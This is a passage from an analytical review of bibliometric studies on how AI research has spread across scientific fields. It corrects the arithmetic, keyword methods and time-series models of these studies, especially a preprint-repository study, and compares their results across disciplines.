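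(20 + 2 + 7.5 + 7.5) / 4 = 9.25%.

In this average, one SocArXiv preprint counts as much as 94 arXiv preprints. Weighting each repository by its number of preprints gives a very different answer:

0.824 × 20 + 0.139 × 2 + 0.028 × 7.5 + 0.009 × 7.5 = 17%.

The simple average reasonably describes a typical repository. But most readers would take 9% to mean that 9 in every 100 preprints mention AI, and the true share for this collection is probably almost twice that.

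Some figures for individual subjects don't fit the totals either. The summary puts the AI share in computer science above 50%. Computer science made up about 48% of arXiv in 2025, so its AI papers alone would be at least about 24% of arXiv, more than the "nearly 20%" reported for all subjects together. The main text says only that the share passed 50% in certain subfields, which is compatible with the total.

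The 10% AI share reported for genomics and neuroscience is hard to reconcile with bioRxiv's overall AI share. *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* reports that neuroscience makes up 13.3% of a large sample of biology preprints, and genetics and genomics 6.9%. If bioRxiv has a similar mix, these two subjects contribute 0.133 × 10 + 0.069 × 10 ≈ 2 percentage points. That would account for bioRxiv's entire AI share, with none left for bioinformatics, where Qi and colleagues also report rapid growth.

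The summary also puts the AI share of clinical and social subjects below 5%, although the share is 5–10% on medRxiv and SocArXiv, which consist largely of such papers. Some of these conflicts may come from mixing figures for different years. The charts and main text are a better source for a subject's AI share than the summary.

Part of the increase in arXiv's AI share also came from a change in its mix of fields, because computer science's share of arXiv grew by about 14 percentage points between 2021 and 2025. If the AI share in computer science averaged 20 points higher than elsewhere, this growth would explain about 3 of the 15 points by which arXiv's AI share rose. Most of the increase would still have happened within fields.

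### What the keywords and topics measured

Qi and colleagues give three examples of their keywords, "ChatGPT", "LLM" and "transformer", but no full list. They say they checked the results by hand but don't report precision or recall.

The list of AI terms seems narrow. Computer vision passed an AI share of 1% only in 2019, though most definitions count the whole field as AI. A dictionary that included "neural network" or "machine learning" should have flagged far more than 1% of computer vision papers in 2016. The overall share is also low. Qi and colleagues found AI terms in under 5% of papers on arXiv, while Duede and colleagues found them in nearly 9% of papers across all fields in 2022, even though computer science is much more common on arXiv.

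The keywords therefore seem to track newer terms, especially those for transformers and chatbots. Part of the rise from under 5% to nearly 20% could come from researchers switching from older kinds of neural network to transformers. The rise is good evidence that newer kinds of AI spread through arXiv, but it probably exaggerates how fast AI as a whole grew.

If the search pattern for "LLM" ignores capitals and can match part of a word, it will also flag "enrollment", which is common in abstracts of clinical trials, and "Hellmann", as in the Hellmann–Feynman theorem in physics. Publishing the patterns would let readers check for these false matches.

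The topic model adds little evidence. The paper shows one word cloud for each repository, described as a representative AI-related topic.

| Repository | Prominent words in the "AI-related" topic |
|---|---|
| arXiv | quantum, causal, learning, functional |
| bioRxiv | cell, genes, pathways, signaling |
| medRxiv | covid, patients, clinical, treatment |
| SocArXiv | social, language, policy, development |

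Apart from "learning", and perhaps "language", these words are what one would expect from papers with no AI in them, though Qi and colleagues interpret them as signs that AI has blended into each discipline. A topic about cells and genes would also cover much of bioRxiv, so if such topics had counted as AI, bioRxiv's AI share could hardly have stayed at 2%. The reported shares therefore almost certainly come from the keywords alone. To support them, the topic model would need topics with recognisable AI vocabulary, and yearly shares for those topics.

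### The missing 42,045 papers

Using an interrupted time series, the paper reports that arXiv submissions dropped by 42,045 a month immediately after ChatGPT's release and then recovered. That drop is larger than arXiv's total monthly submissions, which averaged about 15,000 over the period. In October 2023, nearly a year after the release, arXiv received 20,710 papers, according to Infra Finder, a directory of services for open research.

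The explanation lies in how Qi and colleagues set up their model:

submissions = b₀ + b₁t + b₂G + b₃(t × G) + b₄C + b₅(t × C) + b₆P + error

Here t is the month number. G is 1 after the release of GPT-3 in June 2020, C is 1 after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, and P is 1 during the pandemic months from March 2020 to June 2021; each is 0 otherwise.

In the version of this design described earlier, the slope change is multiplied by the number of months since the release, so the other coefficient is the jump at the release. This model multiplies it by the number of months since the start of the data. The gap between the new trend and the old one in month t is therefore

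gap = b₄ + b₅ × t,

and b₄ on its own is the gap at month zero, just before January 2016. It shows where the line for 2023–2025 would be if someone extended it backward by seven years.

If January 2016 is month 1, November 2022 is month 83. The gaps at ChatGPT's release are then

arXiv: −42,045.06 + 477.38 × 83 = −2,423

bioRxiv: −2,348.77 + 29.60 × 83 = +108.

So the drop on arXiv shrinks from 42,045 papers a month to about 2,400, and the drop on bioRxiv becomes a small increase. Numbering the months from 0 would make the arXiv drop about 2,900. With either numbering, the "short-term contraction" that Qi and colleagues describe comes mostly from misreading b₄.

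Converting these coefficients into submissions requires knowing the starting month. medRxiv's months must be counted from 2019, when the site opened. If they were also counted from January 2016, the GPT-3 terms would imply a change of 1,215.02 − 121.57 × 54 = −5,350 submissions a month in June 2020, on a site that averaged under 800.

The remaining 2,400 may not be a real drop either. As with the em-dashes, part of it may come from fitting a straight line to a curve. The period after the release also starts in December, when submissions usually fall. The paper says it controls for seasonal patterns, but its equation has no seasonal terms.

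### Is the acceleration real?

The slope change of 477 means that arXiv's monthly total rose each month by 477 more papers than it had before. Open Data Pages, a website that compiles public statistics, lists about 244,000 arXiv papers for 2024, over 34,000 more than in 2023. The average monthly total therefore rose by about 2,800 papers over one year, or about 240 each month. That is the whole slope, including any growth already under way, yet it is only about half of the reported change.

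Dating papers by their latest version, as in Woit's first count of physics papers, could have caused such an error. Fowlie showed with a short computer simulation that this mistake creates a surge at the end of the data even if the true rate never changes. Suppose a repository receives 1,000 papers every month and authors revise each one exactly a year later. Counting by latest version gives 2,000 papers a month for the last 12 months, because older papers have moved into those months while the newest ones still have their original dates.

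The economics blogger paulgp warns of the same mistake. With the correct dates, annual growth in arXiv's economics papers rose only modestly, from 14% in 2022–2024 to 19% in 2024–2026. Qi and colleagues collected both submission and update dates but don't say which they used for the monthly counts, so this is a guess.

A straight line also fits arXiv's history poorly. In *Is the arXiv Apocalypse upon us?*, Contaldi (2026) finds that monthly submissions have grown by about 9% a year for three decades. At that rate, a repository that receives 10,000 papers a month will receive 900 more per month a year later, and one that receives 20,000 will receive 1,800 more. In a model built from straight lines, this could look like an acceleration even if the growth rate never changed.

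The GPT-3 terms work as a rough placebo test, and the model fails it. Few scientists could have used GPT-3 to write papers in the summer of 2020, but the model finds significant changes in slope on arXiv, bioRxiv and medRxiv after GPT-3's release. The pandemic is a more likely cause, and the model represents it only as a constant shift over 16 months.

The summary also says submissions accelerated significantly after ChatGPT in all four repositories, but the estimate for SocArXiv is 2.43 with a standard error of 4.59, which is not significant.

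### The test that is missing

All of these estimates concern the number of submissions. To answer their question about AI themes, Qi and colleagues needed to apply the interrupted time series to the AI share, but they relied on the t-tests and the line fitted to the data after the release. The t-tests would probably find a difference for any share that had been rising steadily since 2016. The line has a slope of about 0.2, presumably in percentage points a month. They call this "sustained acceleration", but a positive slope shows only that the share was growing after the release. To show that growth sped up, they would have to compare this slope with the one before the release.

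If the share in the arXiv figures rose from almost nothing in January 2016 to just under 5% in November 2022, it grew by roughly 0.06 percentage points a month. From then until mid-2025 it grew by about 0.5 points a month, about eight times as fast, which looks like a clear break from a straight line.

The rise in the share of preprints on AI topics after ChatGPT's release might simply continue earlier exponential growth. Suppose the share was 1% in November 2019 and 5% in November 2022. At the same growth rate, it would have reached 20% by June 2025 without any effect of ChatGPT. The 1% is invented, but Qi and colleagues could have run this check with their own monthly shares.

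Contaldi modelled arXiv submissions, allowing for exponential growth and seasonal variation, and found that growth sped up in mid-2022, some months before ChatGPT's release. AI research within computer science accounted for the change. Outside computer science, submissions kept growing at 8% a year from 2022 to 2025. An AI model collected the data, ran the analysis and wrote the first draft under his direction. A few months is also a small margin when dating a change in noisy data. If the date is right, ChatGPT can't have started the boom in AI papers on arXiv, though it may have prolonged it.

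He found a second break between December 2025 and February 2026, after AI companies released models that can work on their own for long periods. Submissions in mathematics doubled within a year, while the AI categories had no such break. This surge came after the period Qi and colleagues studied. It would tend to lower arXiv's AI share even if interest in AI stayed the same, because most of the extra papers are in other fields.

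### What the researchers claimed

Qi and colleagues are more careful in their discussion than in their abstract. In the abstract, they write that language models have "disproportionately expanded AI-related topics". In the discussion, they caution against treating the rise in AI topics as a direct result of language models, because publicity, funding priorities and government policy also pushed researchers toward AI. They note that a paper about AI may have been written without it, and a paper on another topic may have been written with it. They also suggest that changes in prose may come from a different mix of papers, since abstracts in quantitative fields are denser and those fields now contribute more papers.

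They consider the causal evidence stronger for speed. The average "revision interval", which is actually the time between one preprint and the next by the same author, shortened by roughly 30% after 2020 in all four repositories. But if they date each interval by the first of the two preprints, the average would fall toward the end of the data even if nobody worked faster. The data end in August 2025, so an interval that starts in January 2025 can't be longer than about eight months, while one that starts in 2016 can last more than nine years.

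They also propose better designs for future studies:

- A synthetic control would compare a field such as computational linguistics with a weighted blend of less exposed fields. As with computer science as a whole, the field's AI share is probably too high for any blend to match.
- A staggered difference-in-differences would use the fact that fields took up language-model topics at different times. This could work for outcomes such as team size. For the AI share it would be circular, because the date when a field took up AI is itself calculated from the AI share.
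- Placebo dates, such as 2018, would need no new data, so the team could have tested them in this study.

Others can cite the study without its cautions. *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing* cites it as evidence that language models "led to an increasing number of submissions and faster reviewing". Qi and colleagues say their results do not prove a direct effect on submissions. They had no data on peer review, so they couldn't have measured its speed.

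### The data behind the study

In January 2026, the paper's arXiv page listed only the original version of 18 October 2025, with no journal reference or link to code. According to the paper, the team is releasing its dataset, but the page had no link to that either. No published reply or replication appears to exist.

Readers don't have the study's data, but they can compare its stated totals with arXiv's own statistics. Qi and colleagues say that arXiv grew from 576,864 papers in January 2016 to 2,318,579 in August 2025. According to *Monthly Submissions*, arXiv had received 2,980,812 by 12 March 2026. If both figures were right, arXiv would have received about 100,000 papers a month that autumn and winter, four times its usual number.

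Working backward from arXiv's yearly figures gives about 1.1 million papers at the start of 2016 and 2.8 million in August 2025, so both of the paper's totals are roughly half a million too low. These errors nearly cancel when one total is subtracted from the other. The difference between the corrected totals is about 1.7 million, close to the 1,741,715 preprints in the study.

That figure is exactly the later total minus the earlier one. Yet the paper describes removing duplicates and incomplete records, which should have left fewer papers than arXiv received. The figure may therefore be arXiv's growth rather than the number of records the team analysed. Subtracting the January 2016 total could also explain why the paper gives the period as 115 months, when January 2016 to August 2025 is 116.

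The team also filled in some missing information using patterns from the other repositories, which could make the repositories look more alike than they are. They don't report which fields they filled in or how often.

Other recent studies are much easier to check in this way. Cokyasar published the code for the study of engineering prose, every exclusion and correction to the journal list, and the identifiers of all 1,839,962 articles. For *Em-ergence of the em-dash*, the author registered the analysis plan before running the main tests and froze the code. A second, independent implementation of the plan reproduced the results.

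### A checklist for similar studies

1. Look for the full dictionary. It should contain both older and newer AI terms, with error rates from before and after 2022.
2. Check that the study dates each paper by its first version.
3. Find out what the AI share is a share of, and whether an overall figure averages papers or repositories.
4. See whether the shares of individual fields can add up to the total.
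5. Read the top words of any "AI topic", then some of the papers assigned to it.
6. Make sure that the test for a break uses the AI share, not the number of papers.
7. Compare growth after the release with growth before it, using more than one curve and at least one placebo date.
8. Recalculate any sudden jump at the release date, and ask whether a change of that size is possible.
9. Compare the abstract with the section on limitations. If they disagree, cite the more cautious one.
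10. Look for the code and a list of the papers included.

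## What comparisons across disciplines show

Studies that compare whole disciplines use databases larger than the preprint repositories. They all find that computing leads and that AI has reached every field they examined, but they rank the other fields differently, largely because they count different things.

### AI as a method in 46 fields

Castro-Torres and colleagues offer the most detailed comparison. They calculate the AI share as the number of OpenAlex papers whose abstracts show AI as a method, divided by the number of papers that report any method.

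| Domain | AI as method, 2024 | Highest field | Lowest fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical sciences and engineering | 10.7% | Computer science, 23.5% | Chemistry, materials science |
| Life sciences | 4.4% | Neuroscience, 10% | Ecology, agricultural and biological sciences (below 1%) |
| Health sciences | 3.8% | Cardiology, 5.4% | Nearly all the others at 3–4% |
| Social sciences and humanities | 2.8% | Business and management, 5.7% | Education, arts and humanities (below 1%) |

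Domain averages obscure large differences between fields. Neuroscience uses AI at least ten times as often as ecology, and business research uses it more often than the life sciences do on average. Chemistry and materials science use AI the least in their own domain, but more than most fields in the other three domains.

In the physical sciences and engineering, AI methods began to spread steadily in the late 1980s, reached about 1% of papers in the 1990s and began to grow rapidly around 2015. In the other domains, the share of papers using AI methods grew at a fairly constant percentage rate from the 1990s until about 2016, when the rate rose. Both increases in growth came well before ChatGPT, so a test for its effect in these data should use the faster growth from 2016 on as the pre-ChatGPT trend.

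Castro-Torres and colleagues also measured AI mention, using their list of 60 terms. Mention has stayed above method in the physical sciences and engineering, where they suggest many papers develop AI methods without applying them to a research question, and in the social sciences and humanities, where many papers probably comment on AI. The two measures were about equal in the life sciences until 2002 and in the health sciences until 2014, and mention has been higher since.

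They treat the gap between mention and method as a rough measure of papers that discuss AI without using it. Suppose that 5 papers in 100 use AI but only 3 of these contain a listed term, and that 2 other papers contain a listed term because they discuss AI. Mention and method are then both 5%, so the gap is zero despite those 2 papers. The absence of a gap in medicine before 2014 therefore doesn't mean that no medical papers discussed AI without using it.

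### Other measures, other rankings

Stanford HAI counts AI-related publications in Web of Science, a subscription database of journals and conference papers. In 2025 they made up 8.8% of publications in Earth science, 6.5% in the life sciences and 5.8% in the physical sciences. Castro-Torres and colleagues found a higher share in the physical sciences than in the life sciences. One reason for the difference is that Stanford's physical sciences category includes mathematics, physics and chemistry but not computer science, which raises the physical sciences average most in the other study.

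*From inference to prediction* (2026) measures machine learning papers as a share of all papers in each field in OpenAlex. The share is 15% in computer science, 6% in engineering and 3% in medicine. Medicine still produces 15% of all machine learning papers, compared with 28% for computer science, because it is such a large field. These figures imply that OpenAlex holds about 2.7 times as many papers in medicine as in computer science. Ranking fields by their number of AI papers is therefore a poor guide to which have changed most.

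Gargiulo and colleagues also found that 48% of AI papers published between 1970 and 2017 came from outside computer science, mathematics and statistics. AI research was quite widely dispersed before 1988, with contributions from engineering, philosophy and psychology. It then became more concentrated in computing and mathematics until 2010, so some of the recent spread is a return to fields that contributed to AI early on.

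| Study | What it counts | Divided by | Period | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duede and colleagues | AI mention | All papers with English abstracts in 20 fields | 1985–2022 | Nearly 9% in 2022 |
| Castro-Torres and colleagues | AI as method | Papers that report a method | 1960–2024 | 2.8–10.7% in 2024, by domain |
| Stanford HAI | AI-related publications | All publications in the natural sciences | 2010–2025 | 5.8–8.8% in 2025, by domain |
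| *From inference to prediction* | Machine learning papers | All papers in the field | From 1990 | 15% in computer science, 3% in medicine |
| Gargiulo and colleagues | Papers with any of 594 AI terms | All such papers | 1970–2017 | 48% from outside computing, mathematics and statistics |

### Spread across journals, but apart in content

Duede and colleagues measured 1,293% growth in mentions of AI up to 2022, then asked whether AI was spreading through each field or was concentrated in a few specialist journals.

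They measured this with the Gini coefficient, which economists use for inequality of income. Here each journal's "income" is the percentage of its papers that mention AI. With *n* journals in ascending order, and *x* as a journal's percentage,

Gini = sum of (2*i* − *n* − 1) × *x*ᵢ / (*n* × sum of *x*ᵢ)

ubiquity = 1 − Gini.

If 1%, 1%, 2% and 4% of the papers in four journals mention AI, the Gini coefficient is (−3 − 1 + 2 + 12) / (4 × 8) = 0.31, and ubiquity is 1 − 0.31 = 0.69. If one journal had 8% and the others none, ubiquity would be only 0.25. Ubiquity rose in all 20 fields, especially in the last decade, so new AI journals can't account for all the growth. But ubiquity averaged just 0.15 across all fields and years, so AI papers were very unevenly distributed.

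Duede and colleagues then compared what the papers were about, using an embedding of each paper. For each field and year, they averaged the embeddings of the AI papers and, separately, those of the other papers. The two averages moved apart in 16 of the 20 fields. The exceptions were art, linguistics, philosophy and psychology.

| Field | Change in AI papers' similarity to computer science's AI papers | Change in their similarity to the field's other papers |
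|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | +42.9% | −6.4% |
| Environmental science | +42.7% | −12.7% |
| Medicine | +37.4% | −6.2% |
| Physics | +28.6% | −5.3% |
| Economics | +19.1% | −3.9% |
| Mathematics | +10.0% | −7.9% |
| Education | −12.0% | −1.6% |
| Philosophy | −18.5% | +3.1% |

AI papers in the natural sciences have become more similar to computer science papers, while those in philosophy and education have become less similar. One would expect this difference if natural scientists mostly use AI as a method and philosophers mostly write about it, though Duede and colleagues can't separate papers that use AI from papers about it. Castro-Torres and colleagues found that almost 75% of papers that use AI cite at least one work from computer science, compared with under 30% of other papers.

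The comparison of AI research and other research to oil and water is rather strong. The similarity between a field's AI papers and its other papers averaged 0.94, where 1 means that the average vectors for the two groups point in the same direction. The similarity between a field's AI papers and AI papers in computer science averaged 0.71. Although the AI papers in a field such as chemistry have drifted away from its other papers, they are still, on the whole, much closer to those papers than to AI papers in computer science.

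They also report that as AI spread across a field's journals, the field's AI papers became less like its other papers. Their regression adjusts for fixed differences between fields but not for the year. Over these decades, AI spread across journals in every field, and AI papers became less like other papers in almost every field, so the two trends would be correlated even if neither affected the other.

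### Generative AI compared with other AI

The data from Duede and colleagues end just as ChatGPT appeared. *Rise of Generative Artificial Intelligence in Science* (Ding, Lawson and Shapira, 2024) covers one more year, comparing 14,417 papers on generative AI with about 1.42 million other AI papers, all published between 2017 and 2023. The number of papers on generative AI rose sharply from 2022, most of all in computer science, where there was still about ten times as much other AI research. Generative AI made up a larger share of AI research in art, sociology and psychology. Ding and colleagues suggest that the tools were easy to adopt in these fields, and that the fields were also debating AI's effects on society and education.

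Their search terms probably exaggerate this difference. The terms for generative AI include "ChatGPT", "generative AI" and the names of OpenAI's GPT models, but "large language model" and "LLM" are on the list for other AI. A computer scientist who tested Meta's Llama model in 2023 and wrote only of a "large language model" would therefore count as working on other AI. A sociologist writing that year would be much more likely to name ChatGPT and so count as working on generative AI.

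The study also used a January 2024 copy of OpenAlex, which was still missing many papers from 2023, so it is best read as a record of the first reactions to ChatGPT. Later data show that the growth continued. In the natural sciences alone, Stanford HAI counted 63,547 AI-related publications in 2024 and about 80,150 in 2025, though these counts include every kind of AI.

### Neuroscience: a community of its own

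Neuroscience and AI have influenced each other since the first artificial neural networks drew on ideas about the brain. Fontaine, Gargiulo and colleagues (2023), in *Epistemic integration and social segregation of AI in neuroscience*, traced AI through 421 neuroscience journals from 1970 to 2019. Of the roughly 856,000 papers with at least ten references and ten citations, 26,374 (3%) contained AI keywords. The share levelled off around 1995, grew quickly from 2007 and reached 10% by the end of the period.

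Castro-Torres and colleagues also give 10% for neuroscience, but for 2024. One figure is the share of all papers that mention AI, and the other is the share of papers reporting a method that use AI as a method, so the match doesn't show that growth stopped after 2019. Keywords are also less reliable in neuroscience than in most fields. "Neural network" can refer to living neurons, so some of the flagged papers may have nothing to do with AI.

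Nearly all the journals published some AI research, but 23 of them published almost a third of it (32.7%). Seven of the most AI-heavy journals started between 1987 and 1994, and many of these were devoted to computational neuroscience. From the 1990s, AI papers relied mainly on computer science, engineering and mathematics, and cited physiology less than before. The separation was only partial, because the overall rankings of disciplines cited by AI papers and by other papers became more alike over the period.

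Of 886,074 scientists, 188,325 had published at least one AI paper. (Fontaine and colleagues report this as 16%, but it is 21%.) These scientists fall into two quite different groups. For about 183,000 of them, AI made up less than half of their work, and their training was much like that of other neuroscientists. Only 5,400 worked on AI in at least half of their papers, and most of them came from computing or engineering.

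Fontaine and colleagues counted how often scientists with AI papers co-wrote papers with scientists who had none. They compared that count with the counts in 100 versions of the co-authorship network in which they had shuffled the links at random. In every year, the two groups collaborated less often than expected by chance. The shortfall grew until 2015 and then shrank somewhat.

Part of this divide comes from their definition. Anyone who signs an AI paper joins the AI group, so an AI paper can never link the two groups. One with four authors adds six links, all within the AI group. As AI papers become more common, the measured separation will tend to grow even if scientists are just as willing to work together as before. A fairer test would count only the links from papers without AI. The evidence on journals and training doesn't have this problem and is stronger support for the claim that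 AI formed a community of its own.

### Education: a new subject within a year

Education is near the bottom of Castro-Torres and colleagues' ranking, with fewer than 1% of its papers using AI as a method. Yet few fields took up generative AI as a research topic so quickly.

*An investigation into the scientific landscape* (2024) found 1,838 papers on chatbots and generative AI in education and research from 2006 to 2023, of which 75 appeared before 2019 and 981 in 2023. *A Systematic Review of Generative AI for Teaching and Learning Practice* (2024) used a narrower search and found that the number of papers rose from 38 to 273 in 2023, an increase it attributes to ChatGPT.

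Frumin, Vorochkov and colleagues analysed more than 4,000 publications on generative AI in higher education from 2022 to 2024. Output grew more than tenfold over that period, according to *From Hype to Homework*, a summary of the study by the HSE Institute of Education. More than 60% of the publications mention ChatGPT. At first, many were technical conference papers, but education journals soon became the main outlet. Most of the research uses surveys, case studies and other fairly simple designs, and randomised trials are rare. New names such as ChatGPT, combined with ordinary methods, are what we would expect to see in a new research topic.

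Research on generative AI in education soon developed specialities. Heilala, Araya and Hämäläinen (2024) fitted a topic model to 4,175 articles and found 38 topics in 14 areas. Most of the research was about systems that take in text and produce text, with much less on speech or images.

None of these counts is a share of all education research, so they can't show how much of the field has turned to AI. A search for "generative AI" that begins in 2022 also finds almost no results at first, which inflates the percentage growth.

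Some of the papers may not come from education researchers. *A Systematic Review of Generative AI for Teaching and Learning Practice* found that the leading journals for this research were split equally between education and technology. Computer scientists who began to study classrooms would raise the count even if education researchers did not change what they study. A better measure would be the share of all papers in education journals that are about generative AI.

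The contrast with neuroscience probably arises because using AI as a research tool demands more than studying it as a topic. Training a neural network on brain scans takes data, computing power and specialist skills, which may explain why engineers moved into the field and founded journals. An education researcher could ask 60 teachers about ChatGPT using familiar methods. A single measure of AI mentions would combine the slow change in neuroscience with the fast one in education.

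### Newer counts in single disciplines

*Deep Learning in Astrophysics* (2025) sorted astrophysics papers on arXiv by their most advanced method. From 2000 to 2015, about 2% used older kinds of machine learning and almost none used deep learning. By July 2025, each accounted for about 5%. Each paper could be in only one category, so the total had risen from about 2% to roughly 10%. In particle physics, *The Living Guide of Machine Learning for Particle Physics* (2026) reports that the community's list of relevant papers has passed 4,000 and grows by several hundred a year. The list doesn't include a total for the whole field, so it doesn't show what share of particle physics papers involve AI.

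**Mathematics.** Mathematics and energy research are the only exceptions to the exponential growth that Castro-Torres and colleagues found after 2015. Even so, the share of mathematics papers using AI as a method has at least quadrupled since 2005. This measure misses mathematicians who use AI to find or check a proof, because the proof need not contain any AI method. The share could therefore stay the same despite the doubling of arXiv's mathematics submissions that Contaldi found in 2026.

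**Economics.** The newest figures track how often papers disclose using AI as a working aid. Fourie examined working papers from the US National Bureau of Economic Research and other sources. None of the bureau's assessable papers from late 2022 disclosed using AI. The proportion rose to 3.8% in the second half of 2024 and 13.8% in the first half of 2026, and was 18.1% in the still incomplete data for the second half of 2026. Economists may have become both more likely to use AI and more willing to report it, but neither change shows that they study AI more.

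The large comparisons include very little on law. Duede and colleagues left it out, along with sociology and geography, because their database covered these fields unevenly from year to year. Law also isn't among the 19 broad subjects that Ding and colleagues used. *From Text to Discovery* (2026) reviews how researchers use language models in law and other disciplines. It concludes that use is most widespread in the natural sciences, but it doesn't count papers.

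Arts and humanities papers seldom use AI as a method, but generative AI makes up a relatively large share of the AI research in art that Ding and colleagues found.

### Which patterns survive a change of definition

Computer science has the highest AI share in every study here that reports its share separately. AI has spread to all the fields examined, though to very different levels. These patterns hold whether AI papers are identified by keywords or by a language model, and whether the study covers all papers or only those that report a method. The date when growth sped up is also fairly consistent. *From inference to prediction* finds a jump in 2015, the same year deep learning began to spread in astrophysics.

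The position of the social sciences is much less stable. They rank last or second in Castro-Torres and colleagues' own data, depending on which papers, and which parts of those papers, the model processes.

| Domain | All of OpenAlex, abstracts, 2024 | *PLOS ONE*, abstracts, 2003–2024 | *PLOS ONE*, full texts, 2003–2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical sciences and engineering | 10.7% | 5.0% | 17.0% |
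| Life sciences | 4.4% | 1.6% | 7.1% |
| Health sciences | 3.8% | 1.5% | 4.5% |
| Social sciences and humanities | 2.8% | 2.4% | 11.2% |

The first column covers a single recent year, so its levels aren't comparable with those in the other columns, but the order of the disciplines is still informative. In *PLOS ONE*, the social sciences and humanities rank second even when the model uses only abstracts, probably because the journal favours quantitative research. Their lead over the life and health sciences is larger when the model uses full texts.

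The order of disciplines changes again when AI is the subject. Education ranks near the bottom for AI as a method, but the surge of papers on ChatGPT suggests that it would rank much higher in a count of papers about AI. Anyone who claims that the social sciences "lag behind" in AI should therefore specify which role of AI they mean and whether their evidence comes from abstracts or full texts.

### Did fields with more AI grow faster?

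Castro-Torres and colleagues report how much the use of AI as a method has grown in each field since 2005. Dividing a field's 2024 share by this growth gives its approximate 2005 share. Where they report only a range or a limit for the growth, the 2005 share is also a range or a limit.

| Field | Share in 2024 | Growth since 2005 | Implied share in 2005 | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer science | 23.5% | At least 4 times | At most 5.9% | At least 17.6 |
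| Control and systems engineering | 10–23.5% | 2.9 times | 3.4–8.1% | 6.6–15.4 |
| Medicine | 3–4% | 20 times | 0.15–0.2% | 2.9–3.8 |
| Arts and humanities | Below 1% | 12 times | Below 0.08% | Below 0.9 |

Fields that already used AI gained more percentage points but tended to grow less in relative terms. Control and systems engineering, which had the second-highest share, had the slowest relative growth of all 46 fields. More broadly, only one of the 17 fields in the physical sciences and engineering grew more than tenfold, compared with 16 of the other 29.

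Much of this is arithmetic, because the same relative growth adds more percentage points to a larger share. Very low starting shares are also hard to measure. In the arts and humanities, the AI share in 2005 was under 1 in 1,200 papers, so a few classifier errors could change the measured growth from twelvefold to sixfold or twentyfold.

Comparisons of AI-assisted writing have the same difficulty. *How much are LLMs changing the language of academic papers after ChatGPT?* (2025) tracked words that language models use unusually often across 27 subjects in Scopus. Between 2022 and 2024, the share of papers with "underscore" rose by 3,580% in computer science, while some of the tracked words grew by less than 500% in the arts, social sciences and psychology. The paper concludes that scientists and engineers use AI for writing the most. But in 2024 "delve" was most common in business and in the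 arts and humanities, at 1.67% of papers in each. Authors in some of these fields may have used such words more often to begin with, which would make their relative growth look smaller.

The growth figures since 2005 mostly cover the years before ChatGPT. Stanford HAI's data allow a rough test for 2024 to 2025, assuming each domain published the same total number of papers in both years.

| Domain | AI share, 2025 | Growth in AI papers, 2024–2025 | Implied gain in points |
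|---|---|---|---|
| Earth science | 8.8% | 23% | 1.6 |
| Life sciences | 6.5% | 27–28% | 1.4 |
| Physical sciences | 5.8% | 27–28% | 1.3 |

Again, the domain with the highest share gained the most percentage points and had the slowest relative growth. The differences are small, and changes in total output could reverse them. But AI-heavy fields were already gaining the most percentage points before 2022, so finding the same pattern afterwards does not show that ChatGPT had an effect. A change in the pattern would be stronger evidence, for example if education and the humanities started catching up faster than before.

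## Whether AI topics displace other topics

When a field's AI share rises, the share of its other topics falls, but the number of papers on them may still grow, as in the invented collection at the start. The same can happen between fields. From 2021 to 2025, the share of arXiv papers from outside computer science fell from 66% to about 52%, while their number rose from 120,641 to roughly 148,000.

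In this invented medical field, each paper belongs to one topic. The forecasts extend each topic's growth before 2022.

| Topic | Papers in 2022 | Forecast for 2025 | Papers in 2025 | Share in 2022 | Share in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 50 | 80 | 200 | 5% | 17% |
| Cancer | 500 | 550 | 560 | 50% | 47% |
| Infections | 450 | 500 | 440 | 45% | 37% |
| All | 1,000 | 1,130 | 1,200 | 100% | 100% |

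Cancer research lost share even though it had slightly more papers than forecast. Only research on infections fell below its earlier trend, by 60 papers. AI may have displaced work there, but the end of the pandemic could also explain the fall.

A topic can lose researchers' attention even as its paper count rises. If new tools let researchers write 20% more papers in the same time, 108 papers take as much time as 90 used to. A topic that grew from 100 papers to 108 would then be getting 10% less research time than before.

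The large studies don't compare each topic with its own trend. Most of them measure breadth, meaning how widely papers spread over topics.

### Entropy, the Gini index and distance

Entropy is high when papers spread evenly over many topics. If *p* is a topic's share of all papers,

entropy = −(sum of *p* × log *p*).

The Gini index, used earlier for journals, instead rises as papers become concentrated in fewer topics. It is zero when all topics are equally common and approaches 1 when a few topics have nearly all the papers.

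| Shares of four topics | Entropy | Gini index |
|---|---|---|
| 25%, 25%, 25%, 25% | 1.39 | 0 |
| 70%, 10%, 10%, 10% | 0.94 | 0.45 |

Some studies divide entropy by its highest possible value to make fields with different numbers of topics easier to compare. This standardised entropy is 1 in the first row and 0.68 in the second.

Neither entropy nor the Gini index depends on which topics are large. Suppose infections make up 70% of a field and AI 10%, and the two then swap shares. AI has displaced most research on infections, but both measures stay the same. A growing AI topic can even increase breadth. If a field has three equally common topics and AI becomes an equally common fourth, entropy rises from 1.10 to 1.39.

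Entropy and the Gini index also ignore how similar the topics are, so they treat lung cancer and breast cancer as no more alike than lung cancer and galaxies. Measuring the distances between papers in an embedding space avoids this problem. Real embeddings have hundreds of dimensions, but points on a line are enough for an example.

| Batch | Positions of five papers | Centre | Farthest paper from centre | Average distance from centre |
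|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0, 2, 4, 6, 8 | 4 | 4 | 2.4 |
| B | 0, 0, 0, 0, 5 | 1 | 4 | 1.6 |

The two batches are equally broad if the analyst measures breadth by the distance to the farthest paper, even though four of the five papers in batch B are in the same place. The average distance shows that batch B is narrower.

### Topic variety from 2020 to 2024

Xu and colleagues looked for a change in breadth across 24.3 million publications in 26 disciplines. They used a clustering algorithm to identify topics, calculated indices of topic diversity, and linked related topics into networks. They also measured each network's clustering coefficient, which shows how often two topics linked to the same third topic are also linked to each other. If a topic is linked to four others, there are six possible links among those four. If three of those links exist, the topic's coefficient is 0.5.

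Xu and colleagues found no significant change in topic variety or network structure from 2020 to 2024, but publications related to generative AI increased significantly within the most prominent topics. They conclude that generative AI has shifted attention within established areas without reorganising research as a whole.

Five yearly values can reveal only a large change. With three years before ChatGPT and two after, an ordinary t-test needs a difference of about 2.9 times the usual year-to-year variation (the standard deviation) to reach the 5% threshold. A test based only on ranks could never reach it, because both later years would have less variety than all three earlier ones by chance one time in ten. Treating the 26 disciplines separately gives 130 values, which helps, but these values aren't independent because events such as the pandemic affected many disciplines at once.

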